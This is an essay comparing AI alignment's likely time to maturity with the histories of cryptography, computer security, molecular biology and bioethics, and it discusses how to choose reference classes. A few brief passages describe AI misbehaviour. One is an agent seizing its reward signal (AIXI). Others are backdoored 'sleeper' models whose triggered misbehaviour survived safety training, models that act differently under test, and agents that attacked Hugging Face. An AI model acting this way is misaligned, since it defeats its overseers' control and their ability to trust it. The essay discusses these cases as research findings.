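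AES now protects web traffic, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and bank cards. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) collects the significant attacks from the cipher's first 20 years. The best attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key is roughly four times faster than trying every key, taking about 2^125.87 steps instead of 2^128. A machine that took a billion billion steps a second would still need more than two trillion years. One attack reduces the work for a 256-bit key to 2^99.5 steps, but it requires messages encrypted under several keys with a known mathematical relationship, which a system that picks its keys at random does not provide.

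| Milestone | Year | What decided the year | Years from 1949 | Years from 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining field | 1982 | Researchers founded an international association, a year after their annual conference began | 33 | 6 |
| Agreed definitions | 1984 | Goldwasser and Micali published their full proof | 35 | 8 |
| Standard practice | 1986 | The International Organization for Standardization voted to approve DES, which banks already used | 37 | 10 |
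| Dependable results | 2001 | NIST published AES | 52 | 25 |

The year for standard practice is the least certain. One could argue for 1977, when DES became a government standard, or the early 1990s, when Smid thinks its popularity peaked.

Cryptography therefore took 8, 25 or 52 years to mature, depending on the start and end points. An optimist about alignment can count the 8 years from 1976 to the definition of security, and a pessimist can count the 52 years from Shannon to AES. Bellare, a former student of Micali's, says in *Proofs Probable* that Goldwasser and Micali's ideas created the field, which would make the span to AES about 18 years. A planner who wants dependable results and dates alignment from 2016 should use 25 years, the time from 1976 to AES.

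### Methods that failed after years of trust

Dating cryptography's maturity to 2001 is generous, because some of its other methods failed later. MD5, which Rivest published in 1992, is a hash function, a procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found such pairs in 2004, and in 2008 another team used the weakness to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, lasted longer. Wang's team showed in 2005 that it was weaker than its designers had intended, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

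SIKE failed much faster once somebody found the right idea. Its designers based it on a 2011 proposal and meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA. In July 2022 NIST kept it in a competition for new standards. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

Some of these failures count more than others against the 25-year span. SIKE was only a candidate, and the competition worked as intended by exposing its weakness before anyone had to rely on it. MD5 and SHA-1 were used worldwide, but experts had published warnings about each years before the practical attacks, and a replacement for both was available from about 2001. The threat from quantum computers is the most serious objection. NIST published its first three standards designed to resist them in August 2024,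 and these have had only two years of use. If cryptography is mature only when its public-key methods are safe too, the span is at least 48 years, and by a strict standard the field is still unfinished after 50.

The case for 25 years is that AES solved the field's oldest problem, keeping a message secret between people who share a key, and that nobody has come close to breaking it in the quarter century since. On that reasoning, 25 years is only how long it took to make one central method dependable.

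### Computer security since 1970

The founding document of computer security is a report by a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. The US Defense Department wanted to know whether people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. In February 1970 the task force concluded that engineers could protect a machine if all its users had clearance and guards controlled the terminals. They could not protect a machine that, like almost every computer on the internet today, uncleared people could reach over unprotected lines.

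In October 1972 James Anderson proposed a remedy in a study for the US Air Force. Every request by a program to read or change data would go through one checking mechanism, which he called a reference monitor. It had to be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote the rules for such a mechanism in 1973. A user with secret clearance may read secret files but not top secret ones. A program handling secret files may not write to an unclassified file, because it could copy secrets into it. They proved that if a system starts in a secure state and each step obeys the rules, every later state is secure.

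The proof guaranteed less than it seemed to. In 1987 John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, described an imaginary system that lowers every file and every user to the lowest classification whenever anyone asks for anything, and then grants the request. This system satisfies the theorem, yet it lets anyone read everything. Defenders of the model replied that it assumes classifications stay fixed. Even with fixed classifications, the rules cover only secrecy, not who may alter a bank balance or how to keep a hospital's computers running. Computer security has no single definition comparable to Goldwasser and Micali's.

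The Defense Department tried to turn this research into standard practice. In August 1983 it published criteria for rating computer systems, known as the Orange Book, and it revised them in December 1985. The ratings ran from D up to A1, which required manufacturers to specify the design mathematically and verify it against a security model. Hardly any products reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on a system for the top rating and cancelled it in 1990 without selling it. Lower ratings could also take years. Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996, received the C2 rating in late 1999, a few months before its successor went on sale.

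In 2002 the department replaced the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory checks a product against a stated set of requirements, so two certified products may have met quite different requirements. Someone dating the field in 1990 could reasonably have chosen 1985 as the year computer security reached standard practice, but would later have had to withdraw that date.

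| Milestone | Year | What decided the year | Years from 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining field | 1987 | Companies began selling antivirus software, so the field no longer depended on the US military | 17 |
| Agreed definitions | Not reached | Formal definitions cover only parts of the field | Over 56 |
| Standard practice | 2004 | Card companies issued common security rules for businesses that handle card numbers | 34 |
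| Dependable results | Not reached | New flaws keep appearing in widely used systems | Over 56 |

The first and third years are judgments that could move by several years either way. In the last row, counting from Anderson's study instead of Ware's report would only change "over 56" to "over 54".

### One verified kernel

One part of computer security did get what Anderson had asked for. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, published a computer-checked proof that the code of a small kernel called seL4 does exactly what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave hired hackers access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer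 system, which used seL4, and they could not get from there into the rest of the system.

Counting only kernels could therefore give a finished case of 39 years, from 1970 to 2009. The field as a whole is still unfinished because its experts do not trust the methods that most people depend on. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and verifying it at seL4's rate would take about 69,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to length. Software makers instead ship flawed software and fix it as people find the flaws. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024.

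The seL4 proof also has limits that Klein's team acknowledged. It assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's secrets, and the proof did not cover such attacks.

Cryptography gets credit for AES because almost everyone who encrypts data can use it, and most do. Computer security gets no similar credit for verified kernels because they run on a small share of the world's computers and leave the software above them unverified, though a critic could fairly object to this distinction. The same product can also depend on both fields. Mouha gives the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in a widely used encryption program that let attackers steal AES keys from a server's memory without breaking AES.

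### The case for the comparison

The fullest argument for comparing alignment with these fields is in *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped found. Unlike bridge engineers, who have to find one design that stands up, security engineers need a design that withstands every possible attack, and a long run of failed attacks does not prove that the next one will fail. An AI developer faces a similar problem because a capable system will search for ways to achieve its goal, including ways its designers overlooked.

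Arbital's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing the signal from them. The agent would do this because its definition requires it, not because it had malfunctioned.

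The second argument is that untested claims of safety are usually wrong. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, invented a cipher at college in the early 1970s and believed no intelligence agency could break it. Years later he found the same cipher in textbooks, as a homework exercise in code-breaking. Arbital advises presuming that every alignment proposal is flawed, including one's own, until outsiders have tried at length to break it, as cryptographers did with the candidates for AES.

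Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, goes further in a passage that opens *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), arguing that computer security questions are the only useful ones to ask about advanced AI. If programs were as secure as the best ciphers, he reasons, a hostile program's intelligence and goals would not matter.

Wei Dai, who wrote that post and a widely used encryption library, once thought much the same. He changed his mind partly because attackers seemed to have the advantage in every branch of security except cryptography. Even security software such as OpenSSL had repeatedly turned out to have vulnerabilities. On this view, computer security is the better guide to alignment, and cryptography's 25 years are a lucky exception.

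Dai's other reason undermines computer security as a comparison field. Suppose a hostile AI subtly alters someone's robot servant so that it serves the AI while believing it still serves its owner. To say whether the robot is secure, one has to say what its goals should be. Dai concluded that fully solving security is not very different from solving alignment. If he is right, computer security cannot be fully solved before alignment is, and the field's 56 years were partly spent on the same unsolved problem.

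### The case against it

Arbital concedes the most obvious difference, that an AI system should not be an adversary if its developers do their work well. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2023 that the habits of computer security suit a field with intelligent attackers, and that developers who train a model usually have no such opponent. He added that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

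Pope and Nora Belrose added a second objection later that year in their essay *AI is easy to control*. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, run the model through thousands of situations, correct what they dislike and try again. Security defenders can't do any of this with an attacker.

Both objections have force, though evidence has weakened them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from ordinary training, and they behaved like intruders without anyone outside the company directing them. Researchers can also read a network's numbers without understanding them. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. It persisted in the largest models, and training against examples of the misbehaviour sometimes taught a model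 to recognise its trigger more precisely.

The dispute is mostly about how alignment researchers should work, and neither side says that alignment will take as long as cryptography did. A shared need for outside testing is a weak reason to expect the same duration. Cryptography's 25 years depended a good deal on conditions particular to that field. Government secrecy slowed it, but Diffie and Hellman could draw on a theory of which problems are hard for computers, which mathematicians had developed over the previous decade. Goldwasser and Micali used the same theory to state their definition. Alignment researchers have no existing theory of a trained system's goals, and may have to build one first.

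## How long molecular biology and bioethics took

Molecular biology is the study of life through the molecules in cells, especially DNA and proteins. Its founders, like alignment researchers, had no theory to start from. Bioethics is the study of right and wrong in medicine and biological research. Its founders could draw on centuries of moral philosophy and theology, but they had to persuade doctors and governments to listen.

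Molecular biology took 44 years from being named to producing a dependable medicine. Bioethics took 22 years from its first major institute to a set of rules shared across the US government. These end points are different kinds of achievement, which affects what each field can show about alignment.

### A foundation names a science

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 to run its natural sciences division. He believed biologists could progress faster with the tools of physics and chemistry, and from 1933 he paid scientists to apply them to living things. He first called the programme "vital essences". The name "molecular biology" appears in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938) as a heading over eight projects.

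One of them was William Astbury's work at Leeds, where he used X-rays to find the shape of the protein molecules in wool. The foundation gave him $51,000 over five years. It also gave $31,400 over three years to Vincent du Vigneaud at Cornell, who was studying insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar. Du Vigneaud knew roughly what insulin consisted of, but nobody could yet assemble it in a test tube.

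The Rockefeller Archive Center dates Weaver's programme from 1933, which would add five years to every span, while starting from the discovery of the double helix in 1953 would subtract 15. The 1938 date corresponds best to 2016 for alignment, because in both years several groups were at work and somebody had described the field to outsiders. The match is loose, since a funder chose the field's name and the scientists he funded worked in laboratories of zoology, biochemistry and textile physics.

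Between 1932 and the end of 1958 the foundation spent $48.9 million on experimental biology, the wider programme that included these projects. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits it with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly". Weaver made no such claim, and in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* he called each grant an experiment without a control, because nobody can know what would have happened without it. His caution is more convincing than praise from an association of donors. Because there is no control, alignment's funders can't use the history of molecular biology to work out how many years their money will save.

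### From the double helix to human insulin

In April 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, drawing on evidence from Rosalind Franklin, published the structure of DNA. It has two strands, and each of the four chemical letters on one strand always pairs with the same partner on the other. A cell can therefore rebuild either strand from the other, which explained how living things copy their genes. The structure did not explain how a cell uses a gene to make a protein.

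Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. DNA has four letters, so using two for each amino acid would give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which is too few. Using three gives 64. In 1961 Crick, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues tested the idea of a three-letter code on a virus that infects bacteria. Adding one or two letters to a gene ruined it, but adding three close together often left it working, because the cell went back to reading the rest in the right groups.

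The same year, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei identified the first word of the genetic code. They used RNA, the copy of a gene from which a cell builds a protein. They put artificial RNA containing only the letter U into a test-tube mixture that could make proteins, and got a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine (*Understanding biochemistry*). RNA containing only C gave a chain of proline. Mixed sequences were harder to interpret, so Nirenberg and Philip Leder developed a way to test three-letter words one at a time. Valášek, Lukeš and Paris (2023), in *Stops making sense*, date the full deciphering of the code to 1966.

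The next step was to move genes between species. This required enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences and others that join the pieces. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used both to splice foreign genes into small rings of DNA and grow them in bacteria. This step could also be dated to 1972. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, biochemists at Stanford already had the essential techniques by the middle of that year, but they suspended experiments involving tumour viruses, which gave Boyer and Cohen an opening.

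The first medicine from this work was human insulin. Junod (2007), a historian at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), dates the approval letter to 28 October 1982. In one trial, researchers switched 121 of 243 diabetic patients from animal insulin to insulin made by bacteria. Three months later, those patients still needed about the same daily dose. By 2007, human insulin had almost completely replaced insulin from pigs and cattle.

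| Milestone | Year | What decided the year | Years from 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining field | 1953 | Watson and Crick published the double helix, at about the time governments began funding the field on a larger scale | 15 |
| Agreed definitions | 1966 | Nirenberg and others completed the genetic code, so any laboratory could state which protein a gene specifies | 28 |
| Standard practice | 1973 | Boyer and Cohen published a method of moving genes that other laboratories soon copied | 35 |
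| Dependable results | 1982 | The FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria | 44 |

The third date is the weakest, because a method is not standard practice in the year somebody first publishes it. Biologists asked for a pause on some of these experiments in 1974. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, the next year to discuss the risks, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976. Someone who wants evidence of routine use could choose 1976, which gives 38 years and leaves the 44-year span to insulin unchanged.

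The fourth date, 1982, is generous, as 2001 is for cryptography, because it rests on one success. Insulin was also an easy first target because doctors had been injecting animal insulin since 1922, so they knew what a correct product should do and could check the new one against it. Even so, 1982 is a defensible end point because patients could rely on the product, and it is the year to use when comparing molecular biology with other fields.

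### New instruments and simple organisms

For much of the 44 years, biologists lacked ways to see what they were studying. X-rays provided one, because a beam that passes through a regular arrangement of molecules leaves a pattern on film from which a scientist can calculate how the atoms are spaced. Astbury used the method on wool, and Franklin later used it on DNA.

Chemists also made radioactive atoms that biologists could track. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used them to test whether a virus's genes consist of protein or DNA. They labelled the protein of one batch of viruses with radioactive sulphur and the DNA of another with radioactive phosphorus. They let the viruses infect bacteria, then shook them off in a kitchen blender. Most of the sulphur came off with the viruses, while most of the phosphorus had entered the bacteria, so the genes were probably DNA.

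Gene splicing depended on the electron microscope too. In *Wonderful Life*, an interview with Gitschier, Boyer recalls sending an enzyme from his laboratory to Stanford, where Janet Mertz and Ron Davis used it to cut the DNA of a virus. They saw through the microscope that the cut pieces closed into circles at low temperatures. This was the first evidence that the enzyme leaves ends that stick together, which makes it useful for joining genes.

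Simple organisms made molecular biology experiments fast and easy to compare. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so one cell in the evening can become millions by morning. In the 1940s Max Delbrück persuaded researchers studying bacterial viruses to concentrate on the same few strains, so that laboratories could check each other's results.

The gamble on simple organisms succeeded because nearly all living things use the same genetic code, which nobody knew in 1938. If bacteria and people had used different codes, studying bacteria would have taught biologists much less about human genes, and a bacterium given the human insulin gene would not have made insulin.

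### Why interpretability researchers like the comparison

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. They often compare themselves to biologists, because training produces a network much as evolution produces a cell, without anyone designing the parts. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues compared studying a network's individual components to the first use of microscopes on living tissue.

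Anthropic researchers took the comparison further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced that step with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Geneticists do something similar when they change one gene and observe the result.

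Alignment researchers have also borrowed the idea of test organisms. They deliberately train models to misbehave, as Hubinger's team did, and call them "model organisms".

If the comparison holds, there is reason to expect less than 44 years. Interpretability researchers have complete access to a network, as Pope and Belrose described, and they can repeat an experiment exactly, at little cost, in seconds. Hershey and Chase had neither advantage. Molecular biologists also spent years on chemistry that has no counterpart in software, such as purifying unstable proteins.

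Alignment could take longer to mature than molecular biology did. Interpretability researchers have found similar structures in different networks, but nothing as universal as the genetic code, so a result from a small model may not hold in a large one. Companies also replace their leading models within months and may change how they build them, whereas *E. coli* was much the same organism in 1982 as in 1940. Anthropic's team reported that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

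A capable AI system might behave differently in an experiment if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Biologists did not have this problem with bacteria, but they still had trouble studying them.

It can also take a long time to get from understanding a mechanism to controlling it. In 1949 Linus Pauling and his colleagues traced sickle-cell disease to an abnormal protein. The FDA approved the first treatment that edits patients' genes, which was for that disease, in December 2023, 74 years later. Interpretability researchers could likewise find the cause of a fault long before anyone can remove it safely. If so, the double helix would be a better guide to their progress than insulin, and 15 years would badly underestimate the wait for dependable methods.

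### How funders and institutions built bioethics

Bioethics interests alignment's funders for a more practical reason, as an example of how philanthropists built up a young field. Muehlhauser (2017) examined such efforts in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* and studied bioethics the most thoroughly. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, later a major funder of alignment research, and chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it looked in mid-2016.

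Until the 1960s, Americans generally left medical ethics to doctors. Then heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that doctors had not faced before, and scandals damaged trust in them. In one scandal, the Tuskegee study, US government researchers withheld treatment from about 400 Black men with syphilis until a newspaper exposed the study in 1972.

Muehlhauser largely accepts the historian Robert Baker's explanation of what followed. From 1903 the American Medical Association had left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. The profession had little advice to offer officials and judges, who turned to a small group of theologians, philosophers and lawyers. European medical associations had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence there. The 22-year span therefore applies to the United States, and the European span might be longer.

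The outsiders were ready because funders had given them somewhere to work. In 1969 Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded the Hastings Center with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, individual donors and a federal agency. It hired researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

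Muehlhauser estimates that building bioethics cost $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the money probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics, but he also thinks the funders were lucky, and he can't say how the field would have grown without them. Weaver had the same difficulty with molecular biology.

Bioethics spread quickly through American medical schools and hospitals. A 1972 survey found that none of the 94 schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent required one by 1984. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in about 4 percent of hospitals. By 1985, after a presidential commission had recommended them, the figure was 60 percent. The two surveys may have counted different kinds of hospital, given how large the jump is, but the share clearly rose.

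Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that stalled despite decades of support, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. The latter overlaps with atomically precise manufacturing, an unfinished field in Snodin and Kinniment's sample. Advocates of both cryonics and nanotechnology sought public attention before they had done much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, because the central claims of both fields may be unworkable. His cases suggest that money and institutes help a field when someone already wants its advice.

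### From principles to rules

After the Tuskegee scandal, Congress set up a commission in 1974 to recommend rules for research on people. Its Belmont Report named three principles: respect for persons, which includes letting them decide for themselves; beneficence, or doing good and avoiding harm; and justice in who bears the risks and gets the benefits. Muehlhauser dates the report to 1978, when the commission finished it, but the government published it in the Federal Register in April 1979.

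Tom Beauchamp, the report's main author, worked at the Kennedy Institute. In 1979 he and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which set out four similar principles for medicine as a whole. Medical schools were starting to require ethics courses, and few other textbooks existed, so a generation of doctors learned to discuss ethics in the book's terms.

In 1991, 15 federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule. It requires researchers to obtain informed consent from the people they study, and a review board must approve most projects before they start.

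| Milestone | Year | What decided the year | Years from 1947 | Years from 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining field | 1974 | Congress set up its commission, and two institutes with separate funders were well established | 27 | 5 |
| Agreed definitions | 1979 | The government published the Belmont Report, and Beauchamp and Childress published their book | 32 | 10 |
| Standard practice | 1991 | Federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule | 44 | 22 |
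| Dependable results | No clear equivalent | Nobody can test an ethical judgment as doctors test a drug | – | – |

The 1947 column dates bioethics from the Nuremberg Code. American judges wrote the code at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and its first point is that the subject's voluntary consent is essential. The code is older than the field, much as Wiener's 1960 warning is older than alignment research. For decades it had little effect on American practice, and the Tuskegee study continued for another 25 years. Someone who dates bioethics from 1947 should date alignment from 1960, which would make alignment 66 years old. The 1947 start gives bioethics a span of 44 years, which matches molecular biology's only by coincidence.

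If bioethics is dated from 1969, the matching date for alignment is harder to identify. The Hastings Center, founded that year, resembles Yudkowsky's institute, founded in 2000, since both were small private organisations devoted to a new subject. But scholars had been meeting at conferences on medical ethics throughout the 1960s, and the field grew quickly once the center opened. Alignment was in a similar position in 2016, so a planner who dates it from then can reasonably use 22 years for bioethics, while keeping in mind where that span ends.

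### Acceptance without a solution

Bioethics matured by winning acceptance from institutions. Nobody proved its principles correct, and bioethicists still disagree about euthanasia and abortion. In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that the four principles amount to a checklist, with no theory to settle conflicts between them. For example, if a patient refuses treatment that would save her life, autonomy favours letting her refuse and beneficence favours treating her. The principles gave people a shared vocabulary, which is less than the formal definition of security that Goldwasser and Micali gave cryptographers.

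Acceptance of bioethics did not make research reliably safe, either. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that had passed ethical review. The FDA later found that the researchers had failed to report serious side effects in earlier patients. The 22 years to the Common Rule are therefore the time bioethics took to become standard practice, whereas cryptography's 25 years and molecular biology's 44 are the time those fields took to produce dependable results.

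The main objection to using bioethics as a guide to alignment is that researchers can follow a rule such as asking for consent as soon as they learn of it, but nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably pursue its intended goals. A government could therefore write an alignment rule within 22 years without anyone having a method to satisfy it.

Bioethicists also filled a gap that doctors had left. AI companies have not left alignment to outsiders in the same way, because they employ many of its researchers and own the systems under study. Outsiders may find it harder to gain authority over alignment than Callahan and Beauchamp did over medicine, although a company can adopt a new method without waiting for a regulator.

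Still, alignment has problems similar to those of bioethics. Someone has to decide whose intentions a system should follow when its developer, its user and the public want different things, and no experiment will settle that. Companies also have to accept outside review before it can do any good. Rules on testing and disclosure need no technical breakthrough, and the history of bioethics suggests that they can spread within a couple of decades when scandals create demand for them and trained specialists have advice ready.

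After a technical problem is solved, people still have to adopt the solution. Only a small share of computers run verified kernels like seL4, for example. If alignment researchers find a dependable method, it will not protect anyone until developers adopt it, so a forecast that stops at the discovery will be too short.

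## Choosing comparison fields and combining them

The four comparison fields give four different estimates of how long alignment will take to mature. The table adds the time each field took to mature to two possible start dates for alignment: the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and the founding of Yudkowsky's institute in 2000.

| Field | Span in years | Where the span ends | Counting from 2016 | Counting from 2000 |
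|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | 22 | Standard practice | 2038 | 2022 |
| Cryptography | 25 | Dependable results | 2041 | 2025 |
| Molecular biology | 44 | Dependable results | 2060 | 2044 |
| Computer security | Over 56 | Dependable results, not yet reached | After 2072 | After 2056 |

The dates counted from 2016 differ by more than three decades. A funder who expects dependable methods by 2041 can count on people already training as researchers, while one who expects them after 2072 is relying partly on people not yet born.

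The bioethics date estimates when alignment will have shared rules, rather than working methods. The calculations below include it because funders have used bioethics as a model for building the alignment field, and because leaving it out changes the answer a lot.

Two of the dates counted from 2000 have passed without alignment reaching either milestone. A planner who prefers the 2000 start could drop the fields that matured in less time than alignment has already taken, which leaves molecular biology and computer security and a date of 2044 or later. The planner could instead start the comparison fields earlier too. Cryptography took 52 years from Shannon's 1949 paper, which gives 2052, and molecular biology took 49 years from the start of Weaver's programme in 1933, which gives 2049. Either way, a consistent use of the 2000 start gives little support for an early date.

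### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that a forecaster should narrow a class only by features that affect the outcome. Someone valuing a house should compare it with others that have the same number of bathrooms, because bathrooms affect the price, but should ignore the street number. The best class contains the cases that share every relevant feature, provided there are enough such cases.

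Franklin's example is the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler. The court had to estimate how much he had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven earlier, undetected trips. It used the average amount officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but there was no reason to think that job was related to how much heroin a smuggler carried.

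For alignment, the relevant features might be an opponent who searches for weaknesses, a subject that nobody designed in detail, and a dispute about values. No past field clearly has all three, so the narrowest class is empty. The wider classes give conflicting estimates, as in a puzzle that Franklin quotes. Suppose 99 percent of Texans are millionaires but only 1 percent of philosophers are, and nobody has figures on Texan philosophers. The puzzle is whether Jones, a Texan philosopher, is a millionaire. Franklin calls the general problem unsolved. It hardly matters which estimate a forecaster uses if the two are close, but if they are far apart, any combination of them is unreliable, and people can only argue about which feature matters more.

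In the interview on the Conversable Economist blog, Kahneman advised comparing several classes and thinking harder if they disagree. A planner can try this on the first milestone, when a field becomes self-sustaining. Bioethics took 5 years (from 1969), cryptography 6 (from 1976), computer security 17 (from 1970) and molecular biology 15 (from 1938), with a median of about 11. Half of Snodin and Kinniment's ten technology fields were self-sustaining by year 19. These two figures are close enough to suggest one to two decades. Alignment took 7 years counting from 2016, or 23 counting from 2000. Snodin and Kinniment did not date when fields began to produce dependable results, so nobody can run the same check on that milestone, which matters most.

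*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) offers a more mathematical approach, drawn from the law. In a hypothetical case, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. She has to show that the spill doubled her risk, so she tries to make her earlier risk look low by using figures for women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The company points out that she smokes, which would put her in a higher-risk class. Both classes are plausible, and a jury's intuition does little to help choose between them.

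Cheng's solution is to treat the choice of a class as a problem of fitting a curve. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against the hours they study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A very wiggly curve passes close to every point, but it follows random noise and predicts the next group of students badly. A class that is too broad fails in the same way as the straight line, and a class that is too narrow fails in the same way as the wiggly curve. Statisticians have formulas that reward a close fit and penalise complexity. The best known is Akaike's information criterion:

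AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability it assigns to the data when those quantities take their best-fitting values. The model with the lower score is better.

Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the best possible reference class, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better. A similar comparison would suit reference-class tennis, since each player has already named a class. Franklin agrees that the method is workable, though he notes that statisticians have equally credible alternatives and still disagree about the theory behind them.

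For alignment, four comparison fields are too few to test even the simplest way of dividing them. Suppose someone splits them into fields with opponents (cryptography and computer security) and fields without (molecular biology and bioethics). A simple model of this split estimates three quantities: an average span for each group and one figure for how much spans vary. For small samples, statisticians add a further penalty of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the score, where n is the number of cases and k is the number of estimated quantities. With four fields and three quantities, the denominator is zero, so the score is undefined.

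Choosing comparison fields is harder when there is only one case to predict. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when two models make predictions about many people, we can use their disagreements to prove at least one of them wrong and improve it. For one person, two equally well justified models can give different probabilities, and no one can say which is right. Alignment will mature at most once, and a single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 40 percent was better than one of 60 percent.

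Agreeing on the comparison cases before anyone sees the result helps even when there are only four. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, the business professor Dan Lovallo recommends that everyone involved, including the most senior decision maker, agree on the cases in advance. Otherwise people adjust them until they like the answer. People who disagree about alignment could write down their fields, start dates and end points before anyone calculates how long each field took to mature.

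### A few close cases or many loose ones

Forecasters want a reference class with as many cases as possible, but they also want each case to resemble the new one. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) describe this conflict in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*. Mauboussin's *The Base Rate Book* reports that about 60 percent of company mergers have failed to create value for the buyer. Deals paid for in cash tend to do better than deals paid for in shares, so someone forecasting a cash deal can get a closer match by counting only cash deals, but the sample will be smaller.

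Theising and colleagues used data to settle the conflict. They forecast sales growth using records of 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company, they found past companies with a similar value of one characteristic, such as profit margin, and used the distribution of those companies' later growth as the forecast. Then they checked where each company's actual growth fell in its forecast distribution. If the classes are well chosen, about a tenth of companies should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecasts, another tenth in the next, and so on. Past operating margins were particularly good for choosing the class.

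The same test on research fields would need hundreds of fields with known spans. Without them, a planner can at least calculate how similar a large sample would have to be. If computer security counts as 56 years, the four spans have a standard deviation of about 16 years. The error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so with four fields it is about 16/√4 = 8 years. With 100 fields that varied as much, it would be 16/√100 = 1.6 years.

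But suppose those 100 fields typically mature ten years faster than fields like alignment. Adding more cases wouldn't reduce that gap, so the typical error would be √(1.6² + 10²), or about 10 years, which is worse than using the four fields. If the gap were only five years, the error would be about 5 years and the large sample would be better. The two samples are equally good when the gap is about eight years. These are errors in estimating the average, and a single field can mature much earlier or later than the average even when a planner knows the average exactly.

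Two large samples of fields exist, but neither contains the spans a planner needs. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) dated 175 arXiv fields by their peak of activity, but fitted their curve of rise and fall to only 72 of them. They left out fields with less than ten years of activity, fields with more than one peak, and fields that peaked within three years of the start or end of the data. The curve fit 66 of the 72 well. The last exclusion removes fields that were still growing, so it would probably exclude alignment today.

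The peak in that study is also the year when a field had its largest share of all arXiv papers. The total number of papers doubled about every six years, so a field whose output doubled every eight years would have counted as past its peak even though it published more papers every year. The sample therefore shows how long a topic stays fashionable relative to others. Singh and colleagues warn that their results do not represent science as a whole.

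*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of over 350 fields to new tools and methods. About a quarter of the fields, such as X-ray crystallography and econometrics, are themselves the new method. Microscopes, spectrometers, X-ray devices and new statistical techniques each made more than ten fields possible. The study explains how fields begin but doesn't measure how long they take to mature. A planner could use it to choose a start date by looking for the tool that made experiments possible. For alignment, this favours a start date of 2016 over 2000, because researchers in 2000 had no capable learning systems to experiment on. The sample includes only fields that exist, so it doesn't measure how often a powerful new tool failed to open a field.

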